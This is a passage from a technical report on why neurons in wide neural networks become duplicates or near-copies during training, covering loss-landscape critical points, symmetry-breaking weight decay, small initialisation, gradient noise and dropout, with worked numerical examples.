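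Wide networks seem to pass near the solutions of narrow ones during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a tanh network with 500 hidden neurons on 50 data points. The loss first levelled off while the output was close to the best fit of a one-neuron network, then fell until the output was close to the best fit of a three-neuron network, which passes through all the points. Xu and colleagues ran 50 trials at each of several widths and found that ReLU networks of different widths lingered at similar loss values, though the wider ones spent more of training at low values. The theorem guarantees that these critical points exist, but Zhang and colleagues rely on such experiments to conjecture that training tends towards the simple ones.

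### How a minimum becomes a saddle

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a critical point, a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so training can escape that point. Zhang and colleagues proved that the numbers of positive, zero and negative eigenvalues never decrease when a critical point passes from a narrow network to a wider one in this way.

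For a split with a fixed $\gamma$, the reason takes a few lines. The split is a linear map $A$ that sends the narrow network's weights $\theta$ to the wide network's weights $A\theta$, never sends two settings to the same place, and preserves the loss. Differentiating the loss twice gives

$$H_{\text{narrow}}=A^{\top}H_{\text{wide}}A .$$

The curvature along a direction $v$ in the narrow network therefore equals the second-order change in loss along $Av$ in the wide one. If the loss curves downwards throughout a $k$-dimensional space of directions before the split, it also does so afterwards, so the wide network's Hessian has at least $k$ negative eigenvalues. The same argument works for positive eigenvalues. For zero eigenvalues, we also use the fact that the wide network's gradient is a fixed linear function $B$ of the narrow network's gradient, because each copy receives a fixed share.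 This gives $H_{\text{wide}}A=BH_{\text{narrow}}$, so any $v$ with $H_{\text{narrow}}v=0$ also satisfies $H_{\text{wide}}Av=0$.

The wider network has additional eigenvalues, some of which can be negative even if the narrow network was at a minimum. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the activation function is $e^z$, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A network with one neuron computes $ae^{wx}$. It has a local minimum at $a=1$ and $w=0$, where its output is 1 everywhere and its loss (half the mean squared error) is 0.25. Changing $w$ raises the output on one side and lowers it on the other, which doesn't reduce the loss.

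If we split the neuron into two copies with output weights of ½ and move their input weights to 0.5 and −0.5, the outputs become 1.13, 1 and 1.13, and the loss falls to 0.213. The one-neuron network's minimum is a saddle point of the two-neuron network, and separating the copies' input weights lowers the loss.

Whether this works depends on $\gamma$. With one input, move the first copy's input weight by $\delta$ and the second's by $-\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so that their first-order effects on the output cancel. The loss then changes by about

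$$\frac{h}{2}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta^2,\qquad h=\frac an\sum_i e_i\,\sigma''(wx_i)\,x_i^2 .$$

In the example, $h=-\tfrac13$, so separating the copies can lower the loss whenever both have positive output weights. With output weights of 2 and −1, separating them raises the loss, and the network stays at a local minimum. If $h$ is positive, separating the copies raises the loss when both weights are positive and can lower it when the weights are 2 and −1.

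With several inputs, $h$ becomes a matrix. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, analysed splitting a neuron at a local minimum with non-zero loss, in networks with one output and a smooth activation function. If all the matrix's eigenvalues have the same sign, some splits are minima and others are saddles. If it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every split is a saddle. Splitting a neuron at a saddle gives only saddles.

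Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training settles on the splits that remain minima. They trained networks of up to five hidden neurons, without biases, on a function of two inputs. Between 10% and 30% of random starts converged to solutions with duplicate neurons. With biases, such solutions almost disappeared. A bias adds a row and a column to the matrix, which makes it less likely that all the eigenvalues share a sign.

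Once the network fits its data exactly, however, every $e_i$ is zero under squared error, so $h$ is also zero and every split is a global minimum. Extra width can turn a poor minimum into a saddle, but the data loss does not push duplicates apart once the training error is zero.

### What the extra neurons do at zero loss

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) studied the perfect solutions of wide networks in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Suppose that a network needs at least $r$ neurons to fit the data perfectly, and that the solution with $r$ neurons is unique except for their order. The $r!$ orderings then give $r!$ isolated minima. Şimşek and colleagues proved that adding one neuron connects all these minima.

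The extra neuron starts with an output weight of zero, so its input weights can change freely until they match those of another neuron. That neuron's output weight can then move gradually to the new copy, with the sum of their output weights held constant. This leaves the old neuron with an output weight of zero, so its input weights can now change freely. Repeating these moves swaps any two neurons without ever raising the loss. This route requires duplication, since moving the output weight between neurons with different input weights would change the function.

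Şimşek and colleagues also proved that, for certain smooth activation functions and unlimited data, there are no other perfect solutions. In every perfect solution, each neuron is either a copy of one of the $r$ necessary neurons or belongs to a group with equal input weights whose output weights sum to zero. They tested this by training 50 networks with ten hidden neurons on data generated by a four-neuron network. All reached a loss below $10^{-16}$, and all 500 hidden neurons fell into one of these two categories. Of these, 34 had an output weight of zero, and 54 belonged to pairs that cancelled exactly. In this setting, any extra neurons in a network that fits the data perfectly are redundant. The theorem does not apply directly to real data sets, which are finite and constrain the weights less.

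The extra neurons also made zero-loss solutions easier to find. With a four-neuron network again supplying the labels, networks with five hidden neurons reached zero loss from only a fraction of 50 random starts, whereas networks with 45 did so consistently. Şimşek and colleagues explain this by comparing the number of flat sets of global minima with the number of flat sets of critical points that come from narrower networks. At width 5, their formulas give 360 sets of global minima, and 150 sets of critical points for each distinct critical point of a three-neuron network. At width 45, the number of these critical-point sets is less than three millionths of the number of global-minimum sets. The explanation is plausible but unproved, because the number of sets doesn't determine how likely training is to land near each one.

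### When copies can separate

Joudaki and colleagues show that gradient descent cannot separate copied neurons with equal input and output weights. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons both have input weights $(1,0)$, and the only training example is $x=(1,1)$ with target 3. If both output weights are 2, the network outputs 4, which is 1 too high. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for each neuron's input weights is its output weight times the error times $x$, or $(2,2)$. A step of size 0.1 moves both neurons' input weights to $(0.8,-0.2)$ and both output weights to 1.9, so the neurons remain identical.

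If the output weights are 3 and 1, the network also outputs 4, but the gradients are $(3,3)$ and $(1,1)$. After one step the input weights are $(0.7,-0.3)$ and $(0.9,-0.1)$, which point about 17 degrees apart. The two networks computed the same function before the step, but only the second network's neurons can do different things afterwards.

Unequal output weights do not separate copied neurons at a critical point, because the gradient there is zero. If the target had been 4, the error would have been zero and neither pair would have moved. Large errors can also produce a zero gradient if their contributions cancel out over the data. In the exponential example above, copies with output weights of 0.8 and 0.2 stay still at $w=0$, because each copy's gradient is a share of a total that is zero. A small random push would let gradient descent lower the loss from that point, but not from a minimum.

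Şimşek and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, neurons that start out different can get arbitrarily close but cannot become identical in finite time. With random starting weights, exact copies are therefore a limiting case. Noise in stochastic gradient descent, among other effects, can bring neurons close to that limit.

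### Features and parameters lost to symmetry

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) treats identical neurons as one example of a wider problem. Swapping two neurons never changes a network's output. The swap is a reflection of weight space because it keeps the average of the two neurons' weights and reverses the sign of their difference. It sends weights $\theta$ to $(I-2P)\theta$, where $P$ is the matrix that picks out the difference, and the neurons are identical when $P\theta=0$. Many other symmetries of neural networks contain reflections of this kind.

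Reversing the difference between the neurons doesn't change the output, so the output depends only on even powers of the difference. Its slope in that direction is zero when the neurons are identical. Ziyin and colleagues derive two consequences from this.

First, copying a neuron reduces the number of features the network can use. In the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights, a network behaves like a linear model whose features are the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight. When two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, the derivatives along the difference between their weights are zero for every input. Gradient descent then converges to the least-squares fit on the remaining features, to which the two neurons contribute only one set instead of the two that different neurons could contribute.

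The second is a loss of parameters, and it holds outside the lazy regime too. If the difference is zero, its gradient is also zero, so it stays zero at every later step. The proof covers both full-batch and stochastic gradient descent. Throughout training, the network is equivalent to one with $\operatorname{rank}(P)$ fewer parameters, where $\operatorname{rank}(P)$ is the number of independent directions that the symmetry freezes.

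In an MNIST network, a hidden neuron with 784 input weights, one bias and ten output weights has 795 parameters. If 500 neurons in a layer of 1,000 start out identical, they train as one neuron, which makes 499 × 795 = 396,705 parameters redundant. The layer can then represent only as much as a layer of 501 neurons. This is less than 1,000 distinct neurons could represent, but it affects the result only if 501 are too few for the task.

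Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, starting with some of the hidden neurons identical. Under both SGD and Adam, the network got stuck at a higher training loss when more neurons started out identical. After they removed the symmetry, the starting point no longer affected the final solution. The experiment confirms that exact copies can obstruct fitting. Because the researchers created the copies deliberately and tracked training loss, it doesn't show that ordinary training gets stuck in this way, or that escaping improves performance on new images.

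### Removing the symmetry

The method that removes the symmetry is called syre. It draws a small random vector $\theta_0$ once, before training, and keeps it fixed. With $\ell$ for the original loss and $\lambda$ for the strength of the weight decay, syre minimises

$$\ell(\theta+\theta_0)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2 .$$

This is equivalent to ordinary training with a weight decay that pulls each weight towards its own random value instead of towards zero. Two identical neurons then have slightly different targets. If the targets for one of their weights are 0.01 and −0.01 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the gradients for that weight differ by 0.0004, which is enough to break the symmetry between the neurons. The random shift and the weight decay are both necessary. Without weight decay, the shift would only move the symmetric points.

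Ziyin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, syre removes every reflection symmetry with probability 1 when the symmetries can be listed one by one. Continuous symmetries, such as rotations, cannot be listed this way, and for them the theory also requires a slightly different decay strength for each weight. The recommended scale for $\theta_0$ is a hundredth of the usual scale of the initial weights.

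In ordinary supervised training, syre made little difference. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, reached about the same accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photo collection with small random shifts as without them. Larger benefits appeared where training was already going wrong. One such case was SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by giving similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. Ziyin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations that a SimCLR network had learned for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

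| Training | Accuracy from the last layer | Accuracy from the layer before the projection head |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 46.8% |
| syre, four variants | 30.7–32.5% | 44.6–46.8% |

Ziyin and colleagues conclude that symmetry explains about half of the gap between the two layers. The share calculated from the accuracies is a little lower, at 42%, since the best variant gained 10.3 points of a 24.6-point gap. The earlier layer, which practitioners normally use, did not improve. They also attribute the problem to a rotation symmetry in the final weight matrix, so the result is little evidence about duplicate neurons in particular.

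The plasticity experiments are closer to the question. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on ten versions of MNIST in a row, each with its pixels in a different order. With standard training, the rank of the network's representation and its test accuracy both fell from task to task. With syre, the rank stayed close to its maximum and accuracy held steady. In a simulated walking task with changing ground friction, syre also preserved rank and performance better than weight decay alone, on average over five runs. Since syre acts on every reflection symmetry at once, neither experiment isolates the contribution of copied neurons.

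Ziyin and colleagues warn that a model without any symmetry "may have undesirably high capacity" and overfit more easily, so they do not recommend removing all symmetry.

### Near-copies that compute something new

The proofs so far concern neurons with exactly equal input weights. As with the near-copies of the 51 and −49 pair, a small difference matters when the output weights are large. Take two tanh neurons with a single input, input weights of 1.01 and 0.99, and output weights of 50 and −50:

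$$50\tanh(1.01x)-50\tanh(0.99x)\approx x\tanh'(x).$$

The left side is a finite-difference approximation to a derivative. The pair's output is about 0.42 at $x=1$, peaks at 0.45 near $x=0.77$, and falls to 0.03 at $x=3$. A single tanh neuron cannot produce this shape because its output only rises or only falls. Yet the two neurons' outputs have a correlation of almost 1. Merging them as duplicates by adding their output weights would give a weight of zero and remove the pair's entire contribution.

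Martinelli and colleagues found that training often produces such pairs. In general, let $w$ be the average of the two input weight vectors, $\epsilon$ half the distance between them, and $\Delta$ the unit vector from the second to the first. If $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero while the sum of the output weights stays at $c$ and their difference grows as $s/\epsilon$, the pair approaches

$$c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)+s\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x).$$

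The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate that depends on $w\cdot x$. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, the gate is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The network therefore has a gated linear unit, even though its architecture does not explicitly include one.

In the loss landscape, these solutions lie along channels in which one output weight goes to plus infinity and the other to minus infinity. Far along, a channel runs parallel to one of the lines of critical points that splitting creates, though not necessarily close to it. The loss keeps falling along the channel, but its slope shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^3$, so halving the distance between the neurons makes the slope eight times smaller. The curvature across the channel grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so gradient descent with a fixed step size eventually takes steps too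 large for the narrowing channel and gets stuck. Weight decay also stops it, because it penalises large output weights. In both cases the result looks like an ordinary flat minimum that contains two redundant neurons.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with up to 16 neurons per hidden layer on artificial regression tasks, starting from standard random weights. They report a "substantial probability" of ending in a channel on every data set, and a higher one when the target function is rougher, but they give no overall percentage. (The 10% to 30% quoted earlier is for exact duplicates in networks without biases.) They counted a solution as being in a channel if it had very large weights, a pair of neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.999, and recent weight changes almost entirely along the channel. These solutions had training losses similar to those of ordinary minima.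 In one example with two neurons, the best possible fit lay infinitely far along a channel. How common channels are in large models is still unknown.

A channel and a cancelling pair at zero loss can both contain neurons with nearly equal input weights and opposite output weights. They differ in the value of $s$ in the formula, which is $\epsilon$ times the difference between the output weights. For input weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and output weights of 50 and −50, $s = 0.01 \times 100 = 1$. For a pair that cancels exactly, $s$ is zero and both neurons can be removed.

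## Analyses of training: why neurons become alike

Random starting weights make the neurons in a layer different, and gradient flow cannot make two of them exactly equal in finite time. How close they get depends on the training procedure. Theorists have traced condensation to small initial weights, weight decay, the noise in stochastic gradient descent, and dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training.

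### Small initial weights

Suppose gradient flow trains the network $f(x)=\sum_k a_k\sigma(w_k\cdot x)$ on half the mean squared error. Each neuron then obeys

$$\frac{da_k}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_i e_i\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x_i),\qquad \frac{dw_k}{dt}=-\frac{a_k}{n}\sum_i e_i\,\sigma'(w_k\cdot x_i)\,x_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is again the output minus the target on example $i$. These equations are the same for every neuron, and the neurons affect one another only through the shared errors $e_i$. If all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so $e_i\approx-y_i$ (minus the target) until the weights have grown considerably. During that time the neurons move independently under the same fixed forces. If those forces have only a few stable directions, the neurons gather around them.

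For tanh, a short calculation gives the directions. Since $\tanh(z)\approx z$ near zero, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=g\cdot w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=a\,g,\qquad g=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

The input weights grow only along $g$, and the part perpendicular to $g$ does not change. Suppose $g$ has length 1 and a neuron starts with an output weight of 0.001 and input weights of length 0.001 perpendicular to $g$. After five units of time, its output weight and the part of its input weights along $g$ are both about 0.074, while the perpendicular part is still 0.001, so the input weights point within one degree of $g$. Other neurons end up pointing along $-g$, depending on their starting weights. The neurons in a tanh layer of any width therefore form at most two groups at first.

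*Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) generalises this rule. Early in training, a layer condenses onto at most $2p$ directions, where $p$ is the multiplicity of the activation function, meaning the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero. Tanh has multiplicity 1. The function $x\tanh(x)$, an example in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023), behaves like $x^2$ near zero and so has multiplicity 2. In that case, a neuron's input weights $w$ follow $dw/dt=2aMw$, where $a$ is its output weight and $M=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_ix_i^\top$. The neuron turns towards the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue if $a$ is positive, and towards the one with the smallest if $a$ is negative. It can point either way along each eigenvector, which gives four possible directions. Zhou and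 colleagues proved the rule for multiplicity 1 with inputs of any dimension, and for any multiplicity with one-dimensional inputs. The evidence for other cases is experimental.

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no multiplicity in this sense. A ReLU neuron's version of $g$ includes only the examples that activate it, and neurons with different initial weights can settle on different directions. According to *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020), Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) proved that ReLU neurons still concentrate on a few directions, determined by the data, as the initial weights go to zero.

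### One group after another

Two directions are too few for most tasks, so the number of groups has to grow. In their overview of condensation, Xu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons on a function with four folds, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The active neurons gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions increased during training. Once the first groups have fitted what they can, the errors $e_i$ change, and so do the directions in which they push the neurons.

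*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) describes training as movement from one saddle of the loss to another. A network with tiny weights starts near the saddle where all weights are zero. The loss barely changes until the weights have grown along a direction that leads away from this saddle, and then it drops quickly. If the resulting group of neurons cannot fit the data, training slows down again near another saddle, where the loss is as low as that many groups allow. The embedding principle guarantees that the loss landscape contains such points from narrower networks. Then a new group appears, or an existing group splits in two. The effective width grows by about one group at a time, and training can stop once there are enough groups to fit the data.

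Most of this theory concerns networks with one hidden layer. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues proved that, along the fastest escape path from the first saddle, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one, so all the neurons in such a layer have nearly parallel input weights. The largest singular value of layer $\ell$ exceeds the others by a factor that grows as $\ell^{1/4}$. They conjecture that deep networks then visit a sequence of further saddles.

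Small initial weights make training slow. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) gives the length of the first plateau when the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the others with weights of ordinary size. The length does not depend on $\varepsilon$ if $r=1$. It grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r=2$, and as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the length of the plateau with two such layers, but makes it about ten times longer with three and a hundred times longer with four. The analysis assumes a smooth activation function, squared loss, a single output, and a target with some linear correlation with the inputs.

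Rawal and DeWeese also found that when the target contains several features, they all leave the first saddle together, because early growth follows a single direction given by the average of target times input (the $g$ of the tanh calculation). The first group of neurons can therefore represent a mixture of features, so the number of groups early in training does not measure what the network has learned about the task.

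### How small the initial weights must be

A wide layer can produce a large output from many small contributions, so what counts as a small weight depends on the width. Luo and colleagues worked this out for networks of the form $\frac1\alpha\sum_k a_k\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x)$, whose output weights start with a standard deviation of $\beta_1$ and whose input weights start with $\beta_2$. Two exponents describe how these scales change with the width $m$:

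$$\gamma=-\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\log(\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha)}{\log m},\qquad \gamma'=-\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{\log(\beta_1/\beta_2)}{\log m}.$$

Each neuron contributes about $\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha$, or $m^{-\gamma}$, to the output. If small weight changes all move the output in the same direction, $m$ neurons can together produce an output of about $m^{1-\gamma}$ while their weights stay close to their initial values. With 10,000 neurons and $\gamma=0.5$, that output is about 100, more than enough to fit targets around 1. The network is then in the lazy regime, and its neurons keep their random initial directions. With $\gamma=1.5$, the reachable output is only about 0.01, so the weights have to grow to many times their initial size before the network can fit these targets.

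There is one exception. If the output weights start much smaller than the input weights, the output weights can do all the growing and the input weights can stay put. Condensation therefore requires both $\gamma>1$ and $\gamma'<\gamma-1$. Luo and colleagues place the common ways of choosing initial weights as follows, with the number of inputs held fixed as the layer gets wider:

| Initial weights | $\gamma$ | $\gamma'$ | Regime |
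|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and He schemes | 1/2 | 1/2 | Lazy |
| Neural tangent kernel scaling | 1/2 | 0 | Lazy |
| Xavier scheme | 1 | 0 | Boundary |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | 0 | Boundary |

The theorems behind this diagram show that, as the width goes to infinity, the distance the input weights move relative to their initial size goes to zero in the lazy regime and to infinity in the condensed regime. The evidence that the neurons form groups comes from experiments, not from the theorems. These experiments used up to a million neurons on four data points and up to 250,000 neurons on MNIST. On the four points, the directions of 1,000 neurons hardly changed at $\gamma=0.5$, whereas at $\gamma=1.75$ the active neurons ended up in a few directions. The proofs assume gradient flow and squared loss, and the one for the condensed regime also assumes that training reaches a low loss.

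Papers on condensation define $\gamma$ in two ways. Luo and colleagues compute it from the product of the two layers' scales. The overview by Xu and colleagues and the weight-decay analysis below define it for a single layer, whose initial weights have standard deviation $m^{-\gamma}$, and the rest of this report does the same. If both layers share that scale and $\alpha=1$, the exponent used by Luo and colleagues is $2\gamma$, so their boundary at 1 corresponds to $\gamma=1/2$. The overview's run with 100 neurons and a standard deviation of 0.0001 has $\gamma=2$, well inside the condensed regime.

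According to the table, none of the usual initialisation schemes falls in the condensed regime. If very wide networks condense when initialised with these schemes, small initial weights cannot be the reason.

### Weight decay

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, showed how weight decay can produce condensation from large initial weights. They studied ReLU networks with a single input $x$, where each neuron's input weight and bias form a vector with length $r_k$ and angle $\theta_k$. The function

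$$q(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i e_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i\cos\theta+\sin\theta)$$

measures how strongly the output of a neuron at angle $\theta$ correlates with the network's errors. Under gradient flow on the mean squared error, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the angles obey

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=-2\,\frac{a_k}{r_k}\,q'(\theta_k).$$

The strength $\lambda$ does not appear in this equation, because weight decay shortens a weight vector without turning it. Weight decay affects the directions only through its effect on the errors. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards minima of $q$, and those with negative output weights turn towards maxima. With $n$ examples, $q$ generally has at most $4n$ minima and maxima combined, so a very wide layer has far more neurons than directions for them to turn towards.

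Training goes through three stages. During fitting, the loss falls quickly while the neurons hardly turn. Without weight decay, the errors would then go to zero, $q$ would vanish, and the neurons would stop turning. Weight decay keeps pulling the output towards zero, so small errors remain:

$$e\approx-\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

Here $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly weight changes affect the outputs on the training examples.

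In the second stage, weight decay shrinks the amplitude $A_k=|a_k|r_k$ of each neuron. The kernel initially shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so the remaining errors grow in proportion to $e^{2\lambda t}$. The minima of $q$ become deeper and attract the neurons more strongly.

The third stage begins when the amplitudes level off. For a neuron with $a_k=r_k$, the amplitude changes at the rate $-2A_k(\lambda+2q)$, which is zero when $q=-\lambda/2$. At a minimum of that depth, the angle between two nearby neurons shrinks exponentially at a rate of about $\lambda$, so the group condenses.

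The main experiment used 200 hidden neurons, four data points from a function with two folds, and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.12 ($\gamma=0.4$). The loss on the data reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when the neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions. The amplitudes levelled off around epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 the active neurons had formed tight groups, and the learned function was close to the target. The test error also fell long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking. According to the equation, with $\lambda=0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the angles within a group need about 10,000 epochs to shrink by a factor of 2.7, which explains the slow pace.

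Two comparison runs support this explanation. Without weight decay, the same network fitted the data quickly but did not condense. With a standard deviation of 0.005 and no weight decay, it condensed but took longer to fit. Weight decay therefore lets the network fit quickly and then condense, but training takes very long.

The proofs cover less than the experiments. The theorem about fitting assumes an infinitely wide network with $\gamma$ between 1/4 and 1/2. The results for the third stage assume that each neuron stays active on the same examples, that its input and output weights are equally large, and that the minima of $q$ remain deep and move slowly. The 200-neuron run is consistent with most of these assumptions, but no theorem guarantees that training reaches a state where they hold. There can also be more groups than the target requires, as Xu, Lin and colleagues saw with three-fold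 targets.

They also trained a small two-layer transformer to apply pairs of simple arithmetic functions, starting from the same initial weights once without weight decay and once with a strength of 0.8. With weight decay, the rows of the query and key matrices (which determine how much each position draws on the others) became shorter and more aligned, and accuracy on pairs withheld from training was substantially higher. Each setting was run only once, and weight decay acted on every parameter, so the comparison does not show whether alignment caused the improvement. The rows of the query and key matrices are also not hidden neurons in the usual sense.

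Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, proved that the neurons collapse onto at most $2\mathcal P-1$ directions, where $\mathcal P$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training examples into an active and an inactive set. The result holds for any number of inputs and almost any training data. It assumes training with weight decay and with random noise added to every weight at every step, and it applies in the limit of an infinitely wide layer, unlimited training time and vanishing noise. Four points on a line allow eight such divisions, which gives at most 15 directions for infinitely many neurons. But $\mathcal P$ grows very fast with the number of inputs. A hundred examples in general position with 99 or more inputs allow $2^{100}$ divisions, so for image data the bound is far larger than the number of neurons in any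 real layer.

### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so every step contains a random error. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed that this error can keep neurons alike even when the loss would fall if they became different.

The analysis starts from invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that training cannot leave once it enters them. One such set consists of all weight settings in which two particular neurons have the same input weights and the same output weights. Another consists of those in which a particular neuron's weights are all zero, provided its activation function is zero at zero. The question is whether training moves the weights towards such a set when they are near it.

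Let $\theta$ now stand for the difference between two neurons' weights along a single direction. When $\theta$ is zero, both the average gradient along that direction and the noise in it are zero. Close to zero, both are proportional to $\theta$, which gives a process called geometric Brownian motion:

$$d\theta=\mu\theta\,dt+\zeta\theta\,dB_t ,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, $\zeta$ is the volatility and $B_t$ is a continuous random walk. The logarithm of $\theta$ has a drift of $\mu-\zeta^2/2$. The extra term appears because proportional gains and losses do not cancel: a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original amount.

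With a drift of 0.1 and a volatility of 0.5, the average gradient pushes the neurons apart, but the logarithm of their difference $\theta$ has a drift of $0.1-0.125=-0.025$. After 100 units of time, the median difference is 8% of its initial value. The chance that the neurons are further apart than at the start is 31% after 100 units and 6% after 1,000. The mean difference grows 22,000-fold in the first 100 units, entirely because of rare paths on which $\theta$ becomes very large. On those paths, $\theta$ soon leaves the region where the approximation holds.

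In terms of training, $\mu=-L''(0)$, where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta=0$, and $\zeta^2=D''(0)$, where $D$ measures the strength of the noise. The identical state attracts training if

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0 .$$

In the example, the sum is $-0.1+0.125=0.025$, so the neurons come together even though the loss curves downwards between them. The noise strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so halving the learning rate halves the second term. The sum becomes $-0.1+0.0625=-0.0375$, and the neurons separate.

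In one dimension, this condition determines whether there is attraction, provided that the sum is not zero, the loss is smooth and stochastic gradient descent is approximated in continuous time. For the many dimensions of a real network, Chen, Kunin and colleagues proved a condition that is sufficient for attraction but may not be necessary. They did not check that condition in large networks, but looked for its consequences in ResNet-18 and in VGG-16, an older image classifier with 16 layers. Both networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because ReLU has additional symmetries that would complicate the count.

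After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical input weights, and the neurons in a cluster also had similar output weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. The theory treats a smaller batch like a higher learning rate, but the effect of batch size was more complicated. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the number of channels rises from 256 to 512, which suggests the layer did not use the extra width. The count of independent neurons excludes both copies and neurons with vanishing weights, so the drop may reflect vanishing weights as well as duplication.

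Chen, Kunin and colleagues also varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before reducing it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps. Even so, averaged over eight runs, networks that trained longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons and reached higher test accuracy after the reduction. Longer training at a high rate also changes other things about a network, so the loss of independent neurons may not have caused the higher accuracy.

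They could derive a benefit mathematically only in a much simpler model, in which a two-layer network without activation functions (the student) learns from the noisy outputs of another linear network (the teacher). The data contain several patterns, each with a strength $s$, and the student learns each one separately. With learning rate $\eta$ and noise amplitude $\zeta$, it never learns a pattern for which

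$$s<\frac{\eta\zeta^2}{2}.$$

If $\eta=0.1$ and $\zeta=2$, the threshold is 0.2. A pattern of strength 1 survives, while one of strength 0.1, which may well be an accident of the training sample, collapses to zero. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02, so the weak pattern can grow again, but it starts from almost nothing and takes longer to recover the longer the high rate lasted. The derivation assumes inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, noise with a particular structure, and initial weights aligned with the patterns in the data. The collapse is also towards zero, so the model shows how losing weak components can improve generalisation, but does not show a benefit from duplicate neurons.

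*Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks* (2023) links condensation to loss spikes, another kind of unstable training. Tanh networks condensed in runs where the loss spiked, but not in runs without spikes.

### Dropout

Noise does not always make neurons condense. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) trained a tanh network with 1,000 hidden neurons on batches of only two examples, starting in the lazy regime, and found no significant condensation. Their learning rate was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate Chen, Kunin and colleagues used in their long runs, and a lower rate weakens the attraction. Batch noise also fades as the network approaches an exact fit, because each example's gradient goes to zero.

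The noise from dropout does not fade in this way. At each step, dropout keeps a neuron's output with probability $p_{\text{keep}}$ and multiplies it by $1/p_{\text{keep}}$. Otherwise it sets the output to zero. The average output of the network stays the same, but the output now varies from step to step, and squared loss penalises that variance. When dropout acts on the last hidden layer of a network with one output, the average loss is

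$$L+\frac{1-p_{\text{keep}}}{2n\,p_{\text{keep}}}\sum_i\sum_j\big(a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i)\big)^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss. The second term is the sum of the squared contributions of all neurons on all examples.

This penalty discourages reliance on any single neuron. If a layer has to contribute a total of 2 on some example, the sum of squares is 4 when one neuron contributes all of it, 2 when two neurons contribute 1 each, and 0.04 when a hundred neurons contribute 0.02 each.

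The penalty also discourages specialisation. Suppose two ReLU neurons, both active on two examples, must together contribute 1 on each. If the first contributes 0.8 and 0.2 and the second 0.2 and 0.8, the squares of their contributions sum to 1.36. If both contribute 0.5 and 0.5, the squares sum to 1. Differences between the neurons cancel in the output but add to the penalty, so the penalty is smallest when the neurons are interchangeable. With one input and a bias, neurons that contribute equally on two different examples must have parallel weight vectors, which makes them duplicates.

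Zhang and Xu proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one input and an added linear term. Suppose the network fits its data exactly, and two neurons that face the same way have folds at different places between the same two neighbouring data points (other than in the outermost gaps). Then some tiny change to the weights reduces the penalty and keeps the exact fit, so no such pair can exist at a minimum of the penalty. The theorem does not show that training always reaches such a minimum. Zhang and Xu also note, as an exception, that a network trained with dropout on a single data point does not condense.

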